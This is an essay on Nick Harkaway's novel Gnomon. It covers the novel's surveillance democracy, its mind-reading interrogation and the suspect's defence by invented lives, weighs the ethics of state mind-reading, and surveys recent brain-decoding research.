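# Mind-Reading Interrogation, Privacy and the Self in Nick Harkaway's Gnomon

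## The novel and the society it imagines

*Gnomon* (2017) is a science fiction novel by the British writer Nick Harkaway. The main story takes place in Britain in the second half of the twenty-first century, when citizens decide public questions by continuous voting, an artificial intelligence watches the whole country, and the police can read a suspect's memories by machine. The reading goes wrong when the suspect is Diana Hunter, an ageing novelist who has arranged her life so that nobody can watch it. The inspector who replays the recording of her interrogation finds other people's lives where Hunter's memories should be. Harkaway uses the case to ask whether a state that keeps its people safe, and governs by their votes, may also read their minds.

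### How the book came about

Before *Gnomon*, Harkaway had published three novels, *The Gone-Away World* (2008), *Angelmaker* (2012) and *Tigerman* (2014), and *The Blind Giant* (2012), a non-fiction book about digital life. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Harkaway, Nick*, he argued in the non-fiction book that digital technology can dehumanise people but may also save them from slavery to international corporations, so he was not hostile to computers when he took up the subject.

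The novel began as a handful of images, which Harkaway listed in *Regarding Gnomon* (2017), a post on his website: a locksmith's shop with cans of "Universal Solvent" on the shelf, an angel in a prison of light, a man in the water facing a huge shark, an alchemist, a woman in a brain scanner, and a detective trying to make sense of them all. He normally plans a story before he writes it, but this time he started without a plan, and the strands multiplied until rewriting felt like starting a new book every four months. He later told Eliot Peper in *An Interview with Nick Harkaway* (2019) that changing one character's story forced changes in the others. Harkaway had been trying to write the kind of novel that Jorge Luis Borges, the Argentine author of short, puzzle-like stories, said he himself was too lazy to write.

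Harkaway also had a political purpose. He spent much of the first two years on Britain's slide from liberal good intentions into totalitarianism, which he meant as a warning about laws such as the bill known as the Snooper's Charter. It would have made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. The government had dropped that bill by the time he began, but Parliament passed a successor, the Investigatory Powers Act, in November 2016.

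In a later post, which John Naughton reproduces in Memex's *Global Warning*, Harkaway said he began the work in 2014. He reasoned then that liberal democracies might one day elect monsters, so citizens should secure protections against their governments before that happens. By April 2016 he thought he had missed his moment and written only "a sort of melancholic state of the nation". Then Britain voted to leave the European Union, the United States elected Donald Trump, and he decided that he had written a warning after all. Much of the groundwork predates both votes, and the government in the novel was created by well-meaning founders rather than demagogues.

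### The System and the Witness

The System, the novel's form of government, has as few representatives as possible, and citizens decide most matters themselves. Voting is optional, but the state encourages everyone to spend some time on it each week. A personal score, which affects only self-esteem, tracks whether they meet their target.

In a voting session, software assigns the citizen semi-randomly to a group of about two hundred people, which decides a matter as a whole or splits into smaller juries. The matter may be an asylum request, the allocation of medical resources or a commercial dispute. Each member first considers it alone, so that opinions form independently, and members stay anonymous throughout. Those with relevant knowledge can display a marker of verified expertise, though the others decide how much weight to give it, and the panel can call in outside experts who have no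 vote. The software then averages all the responses using Bayesian mathematics, which provides methods for combining uncertain evidence. Within limits, a panel can also devise a settlement that leaves both sides better off instead of picking a winner.

The software also words each problem slightly differently for each voter, to engage that person's understanding, self-interest and altruism. Harkaway, writing in the voice of the System's admirers, presents this as a way to make every choice an informed one. It also means that no two panel members answer quite the same question, and that a machine controls how the problem is presented to each of them.

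The whole country votes on larger questions. During the novel, citizens debate a bill on permanent monitoring implants in the skulls of habitual criminals. The poll lasts a week or more, and voters can change their votes until it closes.

The Witness is the name of both the AI that watches Britain for the System and the police programme that works with it. More than five hundred million cameras, microphones and other sensors supply the AI with information. Self-teaching algorithms, not people, are the first to review and classify this material, and they do nothing further unless public safety requires it. Supporters say that the Witness has no prurient interests and takes no bribes, so nobody's private life ends up in a tabloid, and that no one can hack or distort it. They also say that it tracks patterns of behaviour within families, where police officers once hesitated to interfere, so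 that nobody need live in fear of a partner or relative.

Humans still make the hard decisions because, in the official view, something that is not alive should not govern the living. When a case passes a set threshold, it goes to an Inspector, who combines the roles of prosecutor and ombudsman. An Inspector can apply for a warrant for direct interrogation, in which a machine reads a suspect's memories and sense impressions, with or without consent. The suspect has a right to representation and can appeal against detention to a random sample of fellow citizens.

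Reviewers disagreed about how bad this society looks. Raven, in *Gnomon by Nick Harkaway*, called the setting a dystopia, while Martin (2017), in *A dense, angry fable*, thought a reader could at first take it either way. Jason Sheehan, in Michigan Public's *'Gnomon' Starts Simply — And Then It Goes Sideways* (2018), compared the voting to endless jury duty and admitted that the first fifty or so pages won him over, mind-reading included. Harkaway needs some readers to react as Sheehan did, because if the System were plainly wicked, there would be little to argue about in Hunter's refusal to live under its cameras.

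There are early signs of trouble, though. Neith, the Inspector at the centre of the story, has a flat in Piccadilly Circus with a faulty neon sign outside the window. She has complained about the noise but expects no repair, because research has found that a visible glitch in a prominent place reassures people for several days. The trick is harmless enough, but it shows that the government already measures the public's moods and arranges the street accordingly.

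### The Inspector and the suspect

Mielikki Neith believes in the System. Her personal probity is the highest ever measured, so she gets the Hunter case. In the novel's opening pages she says on camera that she regrets Hunter's death, while a dozen programs check her facial muscles for insincerity. Polling figures on the screen show as she speaks that 89 per cent of the public believe the Witness was not at fault. She finds none of this intrusive. She thinks one benefit of the end of privacy is that people no longer feel socially awkward, since anyone can look up what they need to know about a stranger.

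Diana Hunter is sixty-one, divorced and childless. She worked as an administrator, became a celebrated novelist, then withdrew, and most readers forgot her. Her last book, *Quaerendo Invenietis* (Latin for "by seeking, you will find"), had a print run of one hundred, and she made every buyer promise not to scan it. When Neith looks for another of the novels, the bookseller Saul Shand tells her that Hunter's works are "ghost books". He later explains that they appear in catalogues and auction lots, but he has never managed to obtain one. He also repeats a rumour that the books contain Hunter herself in written form. Harkaway has described *Gnomon* in similar terms, telling Peper that one conceit of the novel is that it copies an image of his own head into whoever reads it.

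Hunter's house is a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electronic signals. Hay Festival's *Fictions* (2018) notes that she runs a lending library there and does business by barter. She keeps no record of the loans, and says that nobody has stolen a book in fourteen years. She once owned a self-driving car and an office chair that warned her about her posture, but she gave such things up one at a time because she was tired of being watched and talked to. Her position in the novel is that the right to be unobserved has a value of its own, which no gain in safety can replace.

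This way of living makes her a suspect. Alexander (2018), in *Conceptual Mass*, observed that her very effort to stay out of sight attracted the Witness's attention, and Hunter concedes that under the System, hiding is antisocial and gives grounds for a closer look. The remaining evidence is thin. In a passage that appears in The Frumious Consortium's *Gnomon by Nick Harkaway, Pt. 1* (2021), Neith notes that someone had sent a tip-off using the exact wording of the Security Evidence Act. Together with a few minor factors, the tip-off raised the level of certainty just above the margin of error.

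### The plot

Hunter declines a verbal interview, states for the record that she does not submit voluntarily, and goes limp so the staff have to lift her. The Witness later reports that she has died under interrogation. According to the summary by the book's publisher, Penguin Random House, this is the first time an interrogation has killed a citizen.

Neith has to find out what happened. She loads the recording into her own brain, where it will unfold over the following days, partly while she sleeps. In the meantime she searches Hunter's house, where she finds an androgynous stranger who gives the name Lönnrot, asks her confusing questions, beats her and escapes. When the recorded memories begin to surface, they are not Hunter's.

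The first belong to Constantine Kyriakos, a Greek banker of the early twenty-first century. A great white shark approaches him in the Aegean, swallows his watch and leaves him alive. Afterwards he carries a kind of shark in his head that lets him foresee the markets, and he becomes enormously rich from a crash that ruins other people.

Athenais Karthagonensis lives some sixteen centuries earlier in Roman Africa. She is an alchemist and a former lover of the Christian theologian Augustine of Hippo, and is grieving for her son. Years before, she forged a scroll about the Chamber of Isis, a magical room that can raise the dead. Now the authorities want her to solve a murder inside the Chamber, which she believes she made up.

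Berihun Bekele is an Ethiopian painter who once made a portrait of the emperor Haile Selassie. He remembers escaping from prison in Addis Ababa after the 1974 revolution by walking through the walls. In old age, in the years around the Brexit vote, he lives in London and works on a video game for his granddaughter Annie. The game, *Witnessed*, imagines a country governed by surveillance and constant voting. Annie's team expects such a country to suit most people most of the time, and puts interrogation machines at its centre. Neith thus finds in a suspect's head a game from several decades before her time that paints an unflattering portrait of her own society.

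The last character is Gnomon, a mind from the far future made of thousands of discarded human minds joined together. It cannot bear the thought that the universe will end, and it plans to kill the next universe and shelter people in the remains. A second vast mind shows Gnomon a way to travel through time, and in return Gnomon must kill the banker, the alchemist, the artist and the librarian.

Names and images recur across these lives too often for coincidence. Experts tell Neith that Hunter has built a narrative blockade, a continuous stream of invented lives that hides her real memories. Neith's suspicion shifts from Hunter to the state. She finds that the cameras do not register Lönnrot at all, which should be impossible, and concludes that someone has compromised the Witness and, with it, the System. Oliver Smith, a traffic planner who had advised her on the case, dies violently in an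 Underground tunnel. Neith discovers that he had belonged to the Fire Judges, five people who could secretly steer the country's decisions, as had Hunter. At the end she learns that the interrogation never stopped and that Hunter is still alive in the chair. She also learns that she is herself a character the interrogators planted in Hunter's mind to break the blockade, and she decides to help Hunter win.

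### The title

A gnomon is the upright part of a sundial, which casts the shadow. Early geometers used the same word for a set square, and by extension it can mean anything that stands perpendicular to its surroundings. Neith first sees it in a file name, MNEITH-GNOMON-10559. The Witness draws these names at random from a list, and its first choice, TORTILOQUY, meaning crooked speech, was already in use for another investigation. Neith finds the substitute uncomfortably apt, because the Hunter case sticks out. She then finds the word in the recording, as the title of a painting Kyriakos buys, another name for Annie's game and the name of the mind from the future. The Frumious Consortium relates the sundial to the book's structure, in which something cuts into each life from outside and changes the meaning of everything near it, as the shark does in a sea where it does not belong.

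In geometry, a gnomon is also the L-shaped piece left when a small parallelogram is removed from the corner of a larger one of the same shape. Adding this piece to the small parallelogram gives a larger one with the same proportions. For example, five unit squares in an L around a two-by-two square make a three-by-three square. Harkaway hints that this definition matters, and it fits the ending well. The interrogators add an inspector to Hunter's mind, and by the time the inspector has lived through Hunter's stories, she has come to resemble Hunter.

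## How the machine reads Diana Hunter and how she resists

### The procedure

After the tip-off, the Witness gave Hunter's interview the lowest priority because the evidence against her was thin. Twenty or thirty such cases come up every month, according to a passage that The Frumious Consortium reproduces. The Witness investigates each one in full as a precaution, and none leads to a criminal case. Neith thinks the experience is no worse than a visit to the dentist. People come out of it happier, better organised and more productive. She puts this down partly to the medical aftercare and mostly to relief, because everyone has secret fears about themselves and the machine has found nothing wrong. She has even considered asking for a reading herself.

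An Inspector needs a warrant before the machine can start. Under the caution that Neith recites elsewhere in the novel, suspects can avoid a reading by disclosing everything aloud, provided that this meets the immediate security need. Hunter will not talk, so the reading goes ahead.

The machine must then learn how her brain encodes experience. Hunter first describes this as learning the language of her neurons, then decides that "dialect" is the better word, because two people looking at something blue see much the same thing. In the novel, men and women still process depth differently, so a man who replays her memories will probably feel sick. Harkaway's premise is that brains are alike enough for one machine to read them all, once it has adjusted to each one.

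Some of the tests need visual stimuli, so the technicians take off Diana Hunter's blindfold. The screens around her display the contents of her head. One shows the feed from her optic nerve, and when she looks at it she sees the image repeated within itself, as in a hall of mirrors. A technician warns her about feedback. When she asks what happens then, he says her head explodes, which she can tell is an old joke. When she thinks "You shall not have my mind", the sentence appears on the screen in a sans serif font.

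Neith dislikes the recording from its first words, "I can see my mind on the screen." The record of a mind under interrogation should be ragged, and nothing in Hunter's file explains such a clear thought. Neith suspects that Hunter was leaving a message for someone.

The machine also treats the people it reads. Hunter lists what it will do for her well-being, which includes preventing bleeding and swelling in the brain and correcting psychosis, depression and low self-esteem. Last on her list is "cognitive dissonance and maladjustment syndrome", which she says almost anyone can have. Raven explains that the Witness usually diagnoses dissent as an illness or a social dysfunction and cures it before letting the dissident go. Hunter expects that within twelve hours she will have betrayed everyone she loves, and that they will all end up adjusted, happy and enslaved. She therefore has to protect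 her wish to keep her secrets as well as the secrets themselves.

Hunter knows that nobody has managed to resist the machine, including spies, hypnotists and psychologists. The one person who came close was a madwoman whose thoughts ran too wildly between the two halves of her brain, and after radical treatment the machine could read her easily. A suspect cannot escape by collapsing either, because the machine can take over her heartbeat and breathing. Hunter jokes that there should be a unit for identity over time, so that the length of a reading would show how real a person was. According to the official record, her own reading took 261 hours, or nearly eleven days.

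An investigator can replay the result in two ways. For a short or simple recording, the machine lays the suspect's mind over the investigator's in real time. This is quick, but it causes a kind of double vision that Neith finds nauseating. For a complex case, the machine stores the whole file in compressed form in the investigator's brain, where it opens gradually, like a dried flower in hot tea. Neith chooses the slower method because it lets her know the suspect much better, although it disturbs sleep. She is sure that the memories cannot take her over, because they are "a set of experiences, not a viral person". London's film studios make lurid thrillers in which such memories do take people over, and the novel's ending shows that this can happen.

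### The narrative blockade

A simple lie is useless against this machine because the liar knows the truth while lying, and the machine can read what she knows. Hunter therefore has to believe her stories. She remembers a training course that taught her how. The trainees learned to follow two streams of numbers, then to count by touch, taste and smell, and eventually to keep track of five streams at once. They then learned to dream lucidly while awake and constructed several identities. Each trainee maintained three cover stories without mixing them and never said anything true about themselves, even the colour of their eyes.

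The course also supplied a philosophical argument. Any advanced civilisation will build computer models of worlds, and these will become detailed enough to contain computers that run models of their own. Simulated worlds will soon far outnumber the original one, so everything a person sees is probably already a simulation. Hunter concludes that someone who thinks the whole world is a fiction can add more fictions to it and believe them just as much. The argument does not have to be sound for this to work, as long as she accepts it while she is in the chair.

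Her second technique is to hide in plain view. Because she can be several people at once, she spreads herself across her brain, "at right angles" to her ordinary thoughts. She compares this to steganography, which hides a message inside something that looks innocent, whereas encryption leaves an obvious cipher. The interrogators can play every memory she offers and still not find her, because what they want is scattered across those memories and they would have to reassemble her first.

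Experts also call the method the Scheherazade Gambit, after the storyteller of the *Thousand and One Nights*, who postpones her execution by never quite finishing a tale. Hunter's version has an extra mechanism, which Chase Pakhet, a professor of semiotics (the study of signs), works out for Neith. The machine's search triggers more stories, so they last as long as the interrogation does. Repetition also strengthens the brain connections that produce them, so the machine reinforces the defence by attacking it. Neith calls the result "not a shield, but a drowning".

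The invented lives withstand interrogation because Hunter makes them out of her own. Annie's software company is called Fire Judges, after the secret group Hunter belonged to, and its mainframe is the Spine. Athenais regrets writing down the forgery that now affects the world, much as Hunter regrets the System, which she once believed was the only way to avoid horror. Such details lead an interrogator who dismisses one life as invention into the next, where the same names return. Kyriakos's guests talk about the game from Bekele's story. Athenais briefly becomes the shark that swallows Kyriakos's watch as she travels through the underworld.

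### One motif through several lives

In the scroll that Athenais forged, the Chamber of Isis is where an alchemist can make the Alkahest, a universal solvent that dissolves solid matter, oaths and even damnation. Bekele paints the Chamber in his prison cell in 1974, then walks out through the wall. He works in sets of five canvases and says that each work exists only in the mind of a viewer who holds all five together. For Kyriakos, the Chamber is a location invented for a video game, but a nationalist churchman kidnaps him to get inside it. In Gnomon's future, it is a doorway through time that belongs to Zagreus, a planet-sized mind. When Neith asks the Witness about the Chamber, it finds no record but adds that this does not prove the place never existed.

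The number five recurs alongside the Chamber. Athenais learns that the lock on the underworld requires five proofs: one of something you have, two of something you know and two of something you are. Annie's team designs a computer login with five requirements: an object, a name, a secret word, a body and, eventually, a connectome, the pattern of connections in a brain. These match the five proofs, since the object is something you have, the name and secret word are things you know, and the body and connectome are things you are. At the last of the five rivers of Hades, Athenais meets a wall of fire she cannot cross, a pun on a computer firewall.

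The lock matters because the interrogators want Hunter's access to Firespine, the hidden control over the System. She has told them how such a lock works, in terms of Greek myth. Niall Alexander's *Conceptual Mass* quotes Neith's later suspicion that the stories are "the message as much as the medium", and the five proofs support it.

Harkaway also warns against this kind of reading. Kyriakos notes that the digit 4 occurs eight times in a row about twenty-three million places into pi, and asks whether he should find that significant too. According to another passage, a sufficiently ingenious investigator can extract a hidden message from any text, so the hard part of an investigation is knowing when to stop. The match between the two locks is more than an ingenious reading, because the items correspond one by one and the lock has a function in the plot. Many of the other fives in the book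 may be decoration.

### The counter-narrative

Neith asks two people how they would have broken the blockade. Oliver Smith, the traffic planner, says he would have used a counter-narrative, a story inserted into Hunter's mind to force her other stories to recombine. Pakhet gives the same answer and explains why it might work. However many lives Hunter invents, they must all revolve around her, because nobody can think from outside her own mind. An interrogator could therefore add coincidences, so that each life keeps running into the same people and symbols until it becomes absurd on its own terms. Hunter has divided herself and part of her wants to be whole again, so the lives would tend to merge back into one person, whom the machine could read.

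Pakhet sees two difficulties with inserting a story. Hunter has made all her lives slightly fantastical, and a story with magic in it can absorb many coincidences. She might also appropriate the inserted story unless the interrogators appropriated her design first. Neith compares the insertion to a cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Pakhet agrees, and adds that the inserted story might already be among Hunter's. An investigator could not be certain which story it was, because if she could tell, so could Hunter. Pakhet also suggests that Hunter wanted to be understood only by someone who had adopted her point of view, but Neith firmly rejects this.

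She decides that the insertion is Gnomon. It is the only story set in the future, so it is the only one that cannot be historically true, and its hero has orders to kill the rest of the cast. She has also recognised Smith among the interrogators in the recording, and assumes that he wrote it. Hunter also doubts Gnomon. She notices that it runs through all her other stories as if it had always been there, yet it feels new to her, and she cannot remember why she would have invented it.

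### The reversal

By this point, events in Neith's world have begun to resemble those in the recording. In the bookshop scene, just after Saul Shand says "ghost books," a line from Athenais's story interrupts the text and uses the same phrase for her scroll. Then Smith dies in the Underground tunnel, and the evidence indicates that a gigantic shark tore him apart. The Frumious Consortium's *Gnomon by Nick Harkaway, Pt. 2* (2021) notes that this impossible death echoes the one in the Chamber, and asks whether Hunter's stories are shaping Neith's investigation or the reverse. Harkaway includes other clues. Neith keeps meeting the same few people, which he elsewhere lists as a sign of dreaming, and at their first meeting Lönnrot asks her when Hunter's interrogation ended.

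The surviving Fire Judges, including Pakhet, eventually ask Neith to take control of Firespine and repair the System. They tell her that living through Hunter's memories has made her connectome close enough to Hunter's to pass the final lock. She pretends to agree and returns to Hunter's house, where she finds a chair like the one in which Hunter died in a hidden room under the floor. She sits down in it, Lönnrot comes in, and the lives start to merge in her head. She now understands that the interrogation has not ended. Hunter is alive in the chair, and London, the murder inquiry and Neith herself are the story that the interrogators inserted.

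This explains why the interrogators would want a detective. They need someone inside Hunter's mind to trace every coincidence back to a single source, as an honest inspector would. It also explains how the plan fails. Earlier in the novel, a character explains why a connectome is hard to forge: the thief has to become the target, and will then no longer want to break the lock. Neith has undergone the same change without knowing it. Lönnrot, whom she has been chasing as an enemy, turns into Hunter and tells her that she has become enough like Hunter to help her. Neith agrees. Hunter escapes, looking much like Annie, and the lives separate again, each with its own ending. Neith survives, alone in Hunter's subconscious.

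It is hard to say whether Hunter persuades Neith or overwrites her. Neith has her own reason to change sides, because her loyalty always depended on the System being honest and she has found that it is rigged. But she found this out inside Hunter's head, from evidence Hunter may have supplied, while her own brain was coming to resemble Hunter's. She could not have checked any of it from outside. Hunter's victory depends on doing to Neith something close to what the machine does to suspects, though Hunter does finally explain herself and ask for help.

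### The self, and what the defence costs

Hunter's defence works only if a self can be divided and shared. Harkaway introduces this idea early, when Neith reflects that a human body includes a population of microbes and that "everyone is a network, or a mosaic". A later character killed off his own microbes with drugs and cultivated an academic's in their place to defeat a biological lock, and noticed that his perceptions changed. Hunter goes further, dividing herself among several people and performing each so fully that the machine reads the performance as memory. By the end she shares a self with Neith, who began as somebody else's invention. Gnomon, another possible cuckoo, asks whether it matters to have been "born in a lie", and decides that it does not matter at all. Neith's choice at the end makes sense on the same view, because her memories and convictions are her own even if someone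 else wrote the first of them.

Harkaway gave a more cautious version in his interview with Peper. He called narratives "compressed expressions of identity", slices that give others something they need to know and leave out the rest. By that standard, the interrogators are mistaken to treat a collection of slices as the whole person. Hunter risks the same mistake about herself. At one point she considers whether she is an ordinary woman in a coma, dreaming that she is a remarkable one fighting the state. A moment later she finds she has forgotten her name.

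The damage is physical too. Each life takes up room in her brain, and she runs out of space once Gnomon is there. She moves part of herself into the regions that control basic functions, erasing what was there without knowing what it did. The doctors think she has had a stroke. She has also lost track of her own plan. She reasons that she cannot win in the long run, so there must be a lie among the truths, one that will hurt the interrogators when they act on it. She has to trust that she once knew what it was. Her resistance keeps the interrogators from remaking her, but whatever happens, she will not come out as the person who went in. She accepts this because the alternative is to sit still while a new form of absolutism takes over the country.

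### Whether the difficulty helps

Darragh McManus, reviewing the novel for the *Irish Independent*, could not say by the end who had done what, or whether any of the characters existed. Alexander had almost the opposite complaint. He enjoyed hunting for the recurring themes but thought the long embedded lives often read like "cheat sheets", with Harkaway's hints spoiling the reward. Both can be right, because Harkaway constantly points out the repeated names but says little about what happens in the room where Hunter is sitting.

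There is a good excuse for how often the narrative points out connections. The interrogators use coincidence as a weapon and Neith exists to notice it, so the repetition is a fair picture of her mind. The excuse can be stretched too far, though. In a review on Goodreads' *Гномон*, the page for the Russian edition, the novelist nostalgebraist complained that with so many false leads, a false note might be a flaw or might be deliberate. Neith, for example, fools a nearly all-powerful AI with an illegal but widely known program, and nostalgebraist asked why everyone else was not using it. It would be a weak reply to say that her world is an interrogator's invention and need not hold together, because that would excuse any error in seven hundred pages.

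Other readers found the work worthwhile. Mond (2018), in *Ian Mond reviews Gnomon by Nick Harkaway*, counted joining the threads among the book's pleasures. Raven guessed the general direction a third of the way in but still admired the last pages, in which Gnomon tells the reader that it now lives in the reader's head. Kara.Reviews, in *Review of Gnomon*, was disappointed that the collapse of the stories led to a plainer question, whether the System is good and who may adjust it. That seems less of a fault, since Hunter is interrogated because she and her former colleagues disagreed about the answer.

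The difficulty serves the argument best in the long middle of the book. There the reader is in the interrogators' position, with a complete record of someone's mind and no idea who she is, and can get further only by following the stories at Hunter's pace. A shorter, clearer novel could have stated that a recording is not a person, but it would not have made readers feel the frustration of having the recording without the person. Some of the obscurity doesn't serve the argument, though. Harkaway admitted to Peper that the book contains allusions and deliberate mistranslations that he slaved over and no longer remembers or understands. The method also requires patience, and one Goodreads reviewer gave up at 32 per cent after stopping several times to ask what was happening.

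## Whether a state may read a mind

### The case for reading

Harkaway has Neith, who is honest and good at her job, make the case for direct interrogation. She says low-suspicion readings are rare, at no more than 360 a year across Britain, and that the subjects usually come out happier. An ordinary arrest does an innocent person some harm even when the police apologise afterwards, whereas, if Neith is right, an innocent person usually benefits from being read as a suspect.

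She also thinks the arrangement is fair. A passage in the reading notes of the arts network FoAM says that "Everyone is equally seen," so nobody can buy their way out of view. Bekele, the painter in Hunter's recording, is furious about stop and search in London, which reminds him of Ethiopia. Neith could reply that when a machine watches everybody, there is no need to pick people out on the street. The System even takes credit for a fall in clinical paranoia. The official explanation is that many patients had really been afraid that their lives meant nothing to anyone, whereas the Witness takes an interest in each of them.

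Citizens also provide oversight, taking the hard decisions partly because "the watcher must itself be watched". Anyone may request restricted information in the public record if they can give a quorum of voters a good enough reason, and the voters seldom refuse unless the motive is prurient.

Some readers found this persuasive. The opening pages won over Jason Sheehan, though he set two conditions in his review, which Michigan Public carried: the suspect isn't guilty of anything and doesn't die. Adam Roberts, in *Of Minds & Men*, likewise observed that most people in the novel are content to be read, and that the country has little crime and a happy population.

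The subjects' happiness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the machine gives people medical treatment while it reads them, and this alters the judgement they later use to decide whether they mind. The low-suspicion readings never lead to a criminal case, so their only benefits are reassurance and medical treatment, and a clinic could offer the same treatment to volunteers. The argument for compulsion therefore has to rest on the suspects who really are dangerous.

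Suspects can avoid a reading by talking, but that choice is not entirely free. When Neith interviews Oliver Smith, the Witness measures his stress and tells her when to ask each question. He is supposed to feel that he has met a sympathetic stranger and is sharing only what he always meant to share.

### The implant bill

The bill on permanent monitoring implants for habitual criminals, which the country is debating while Neith investigates, would go further than direct interrogation.

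Opponents say that a device that constantly observes the brain goes far beyond street cameras, both legally and conceptually. They argue that it would act before any crime, so the state would be prejudging the wearer, and that other uses would follow once it existed. Their most serious objection is that it could correct the wearer's brain in real time, which many people regard as mind control. These arguments rest on an instinct that the state should stay outside the body until it has a specific reason to enter, and that any entry should be brief and proportionate.

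Supporters reply that some people with severe mental illnesses could live in society again, certain that they would hurt nobody, and that this certainty might help them recover. Neith is more impressed by the moral argument that the System promises the best combination of security and freedom, and that the implant would give violent people access to the world without endangering everyone else. Liberal opinion favours a small voluntary programme with strong safeguards against tampering with the wearer's thoughts. Neith mistrusts the idea but expects implants of some kind to become widespread, because they would be convenient and "public morality follows the trend of public desire".

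Bekele's granddaughter Annie has the same argument with herself decades earlier. She has heard that a private prison firm is developing a buttock implant that could knock out an offender under house arrest and call a team to collect him. She first thinks this is much better than a cell, then that it is worse, because any place can become a prison. She foresees a wire into the brain for rapists, "for medical purposes only, of course", and then chips in a large part of the population. She wants people to decide whether to allow such devices before anyone builds them, because money and power will protect them afterwards.

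The opponents in Neith's Britain are right to expect the technology to spread. When the surviving Fire Judges explain themselves to her, they want implants for everyone, not just habitual criminals. They call it irrational to stop at the skin when the machine already sees through people in a thousand ways, and they ask why the country should wait twenty years for something that would wean people off their prejudices.

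In the public debate, even those who would keep the state out of the body also accept direct interrogation without consent as a legitimate exception, so nobody defends Hunter's position.

### Hunter's refusal

Hunter admits that the Witness is right to see her as a traitor to the System, since she has sent private messages on paper, bartered to hide her transactions and taught other people to do the same. Her objections therefore have to apply to the guilty as well as the innocent.

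She says that she does not consent to the reading, and that it would be unacceptable even if it served the national interest. She then distinguishes what the law allows from what is lawful. She argues that people make laws in the image of an ideal, but can also make a law that betrays that ideal, which will be "a law without being lawful".

Neith can reply that no tyrant imposed the System on Britain, and that its citizens govern themselves and could vote to stop the readings. But Annie, describing the game that so closely resembles Neith's country, calls "interrogation machines mandated by the majority" the strand of horror in a perfect world. A majority can easily approve a procedure that each voter expects to happen to somebody else. Neith counts the rarity of the readings in their favour, but it also makes them easier to approve.

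Hunter's ideal is security of the person, physical or mental. She calls it the only fundamental right, because food, shelter and internet access depend on how rich a society is. Under this right, whatever lies inside a person's skin concerns that person alone. This is too sweeping as it stands, because courts in many countries order blood and DNA samples, and few people think every such order is a violation. Hunter therefore needs to explain why reading a mind is worse than taking blood, and she gives two reasons.

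One is that reading her mind would also expose all her friends, for whom no Inspector has a warrant. The interrogators believe that she keeps a list of reactionaries, and she says that in a way she does: "I call it my life." Consent would not solve this. If Neith, who has thought of asking for a reading, had one, she would hand over her friends' confidences along with her own. A defender of the System could point out that a seized diary also reveals other people's secrets, and that courts compel witnesses to testify. But a witness can still refuse to name a friend and accept the punishment, and the machine removes that option.

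The other reason is that the reading comes with treatment. Hunter despises a doctor who attends a torturer's victims without objecting to the torture. In her own case, the medical care makes the procedure look kind and could also remove her wish to refuse it. If a machine corrects her opinions as symptoms, she may sincerely thank the people who did it, and she has no argument to reconsider later, as she would if someone had talked her out of those opinions.

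### Anna Magdalena

Anna Magdalena discovered the flaw in the System, and the Fire Judges, Hunter among them, had her personality taken apart by radical neurosurgery. The official reason was a rare form of epilepsy that caused "transient delusional paranoia". She is probably the madwoman who nearly defeated the machine.

None of the safeguards in Neith's case helped her. The Fire Judges were not "equally seen", since hardly anyone knew they existed. Citizens could not oversee what they had not heard about, and the diagnosis gave them a reason to ignore the one person who might have informed them. It was true that five hidden people controlled the country's votes, but a woman who said so would sound paranoid.

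Neith could call this a crime by conspirators that could happen in any state, and propose to abolish Firespine but keep the readings. That answer is fair up to a point, but most abuses leave somebody who can complain. A wrongly imprisoned woman can appeal, and a later inquiry can release her. Treatment like Magdalena's can leave nobody who can complain, so the power to treat suspects needs stronger safeguards than the power to imprison them. A state could also read minds without treating them, which would answer the objection about dissent but would not help Hunter's friends.

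Treating political trouble as a disorder of the brain has a real precedent. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* (Sankaran and Chiong, 2026) recounts how in the 1970s the US National Institute of Mental Health and the Nixon administration's Department of Justice funded research on controlling urban unrest with brain surgery and electrical stimulation. The researchers looked for the cause of the violence in the brains of Black Americans rather than in racism. Civil rights organisations fought the programme, and the Congressional Black Caucus led the opposition in Washington.

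In her refusal, Hunter claims an absolute right to a boundary at the skin, but she once helped to cross that boundary in Magdalena for the good of the System. Her hypocrisy does not make her argument false, and in one respect her history supports it. She had believed that the System was the only way to avoid horror, and her good intentions did not stop her, so she has little reason to trust those of the people around her chair.

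A harder problem is that Hunter is hiding something the public ought to know. Her memories contain evidence of a terrible wrong to Magdalena and of a fraud on every voter. She regretted it, retired from the project and later worked with Magdalena, but the voters still know nothing when Neith begins her inquiry. An honest inspector who suspected all this would have had a much better case for a warrant than the tip-off provided. Hunter was actually read because the surviving Fire Judges wanted her access to Firespine, not to expose these wrongs. Even so, the absolute version of her principle looks weak once she has wronged other people and kept quiet about it. Her points about her friends and about treatment still hold, because they do not depend on her being a good person.

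### What real machines can decode

Brain decoding, which infers words, images or intentions from recorded brain activity, has advanced quickly since *Gnomon* appeared. Much of the work aims to restore speech to people who have lost it. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and two colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a paper in *Nature Neuroscience* on a decoder that needed no surgery. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund the work, and its summary, *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), describes how the system was built. Three people listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and the team used the scans to train a separate decoder for each person.

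When the same people heard a new story, the decoder usually produced a paraphrase. "I don't have my driver's license yet" became "She has not even started to learn to drive yet." According to UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), the text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. Science News Explores' *Neuroscientists use brain scans to decode people's thoughts* put the word-for-word error rate at about 94 per cent. The team could also tell which of five short stories a person was silently imagining.

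The team then tested whether people could resist the decoder. While a story played, participants named and imagined animals or silently told themselves a different story, and the decoder could no longer reproduce what they were hearing. The second method is a simple form of Hunter's narrative blockade, but it worked under much easier conditions. The participants were masking a story they were hearing, and nobody was searching their memories or treating them for their reluctance.

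Implanted electrodes get much closer to inner speech, the words people say to themselves. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with severe speech impairments from motor neurone disease (ALS) or a stroke. All four had electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Three of them silently spoke sentences the experimenters showed them, using a vocabulary of 50 words, and the decoder got 14 to 33 per cent of the words wrong. Two of them tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rate was 26 to 54 per cent.

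Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder picked up numbers that rose as they counted. When participants thought about a prompt such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder found more words than when they cleared their minds, but its output was mostly gibberish and it could not decode complete, intelligible sentences.

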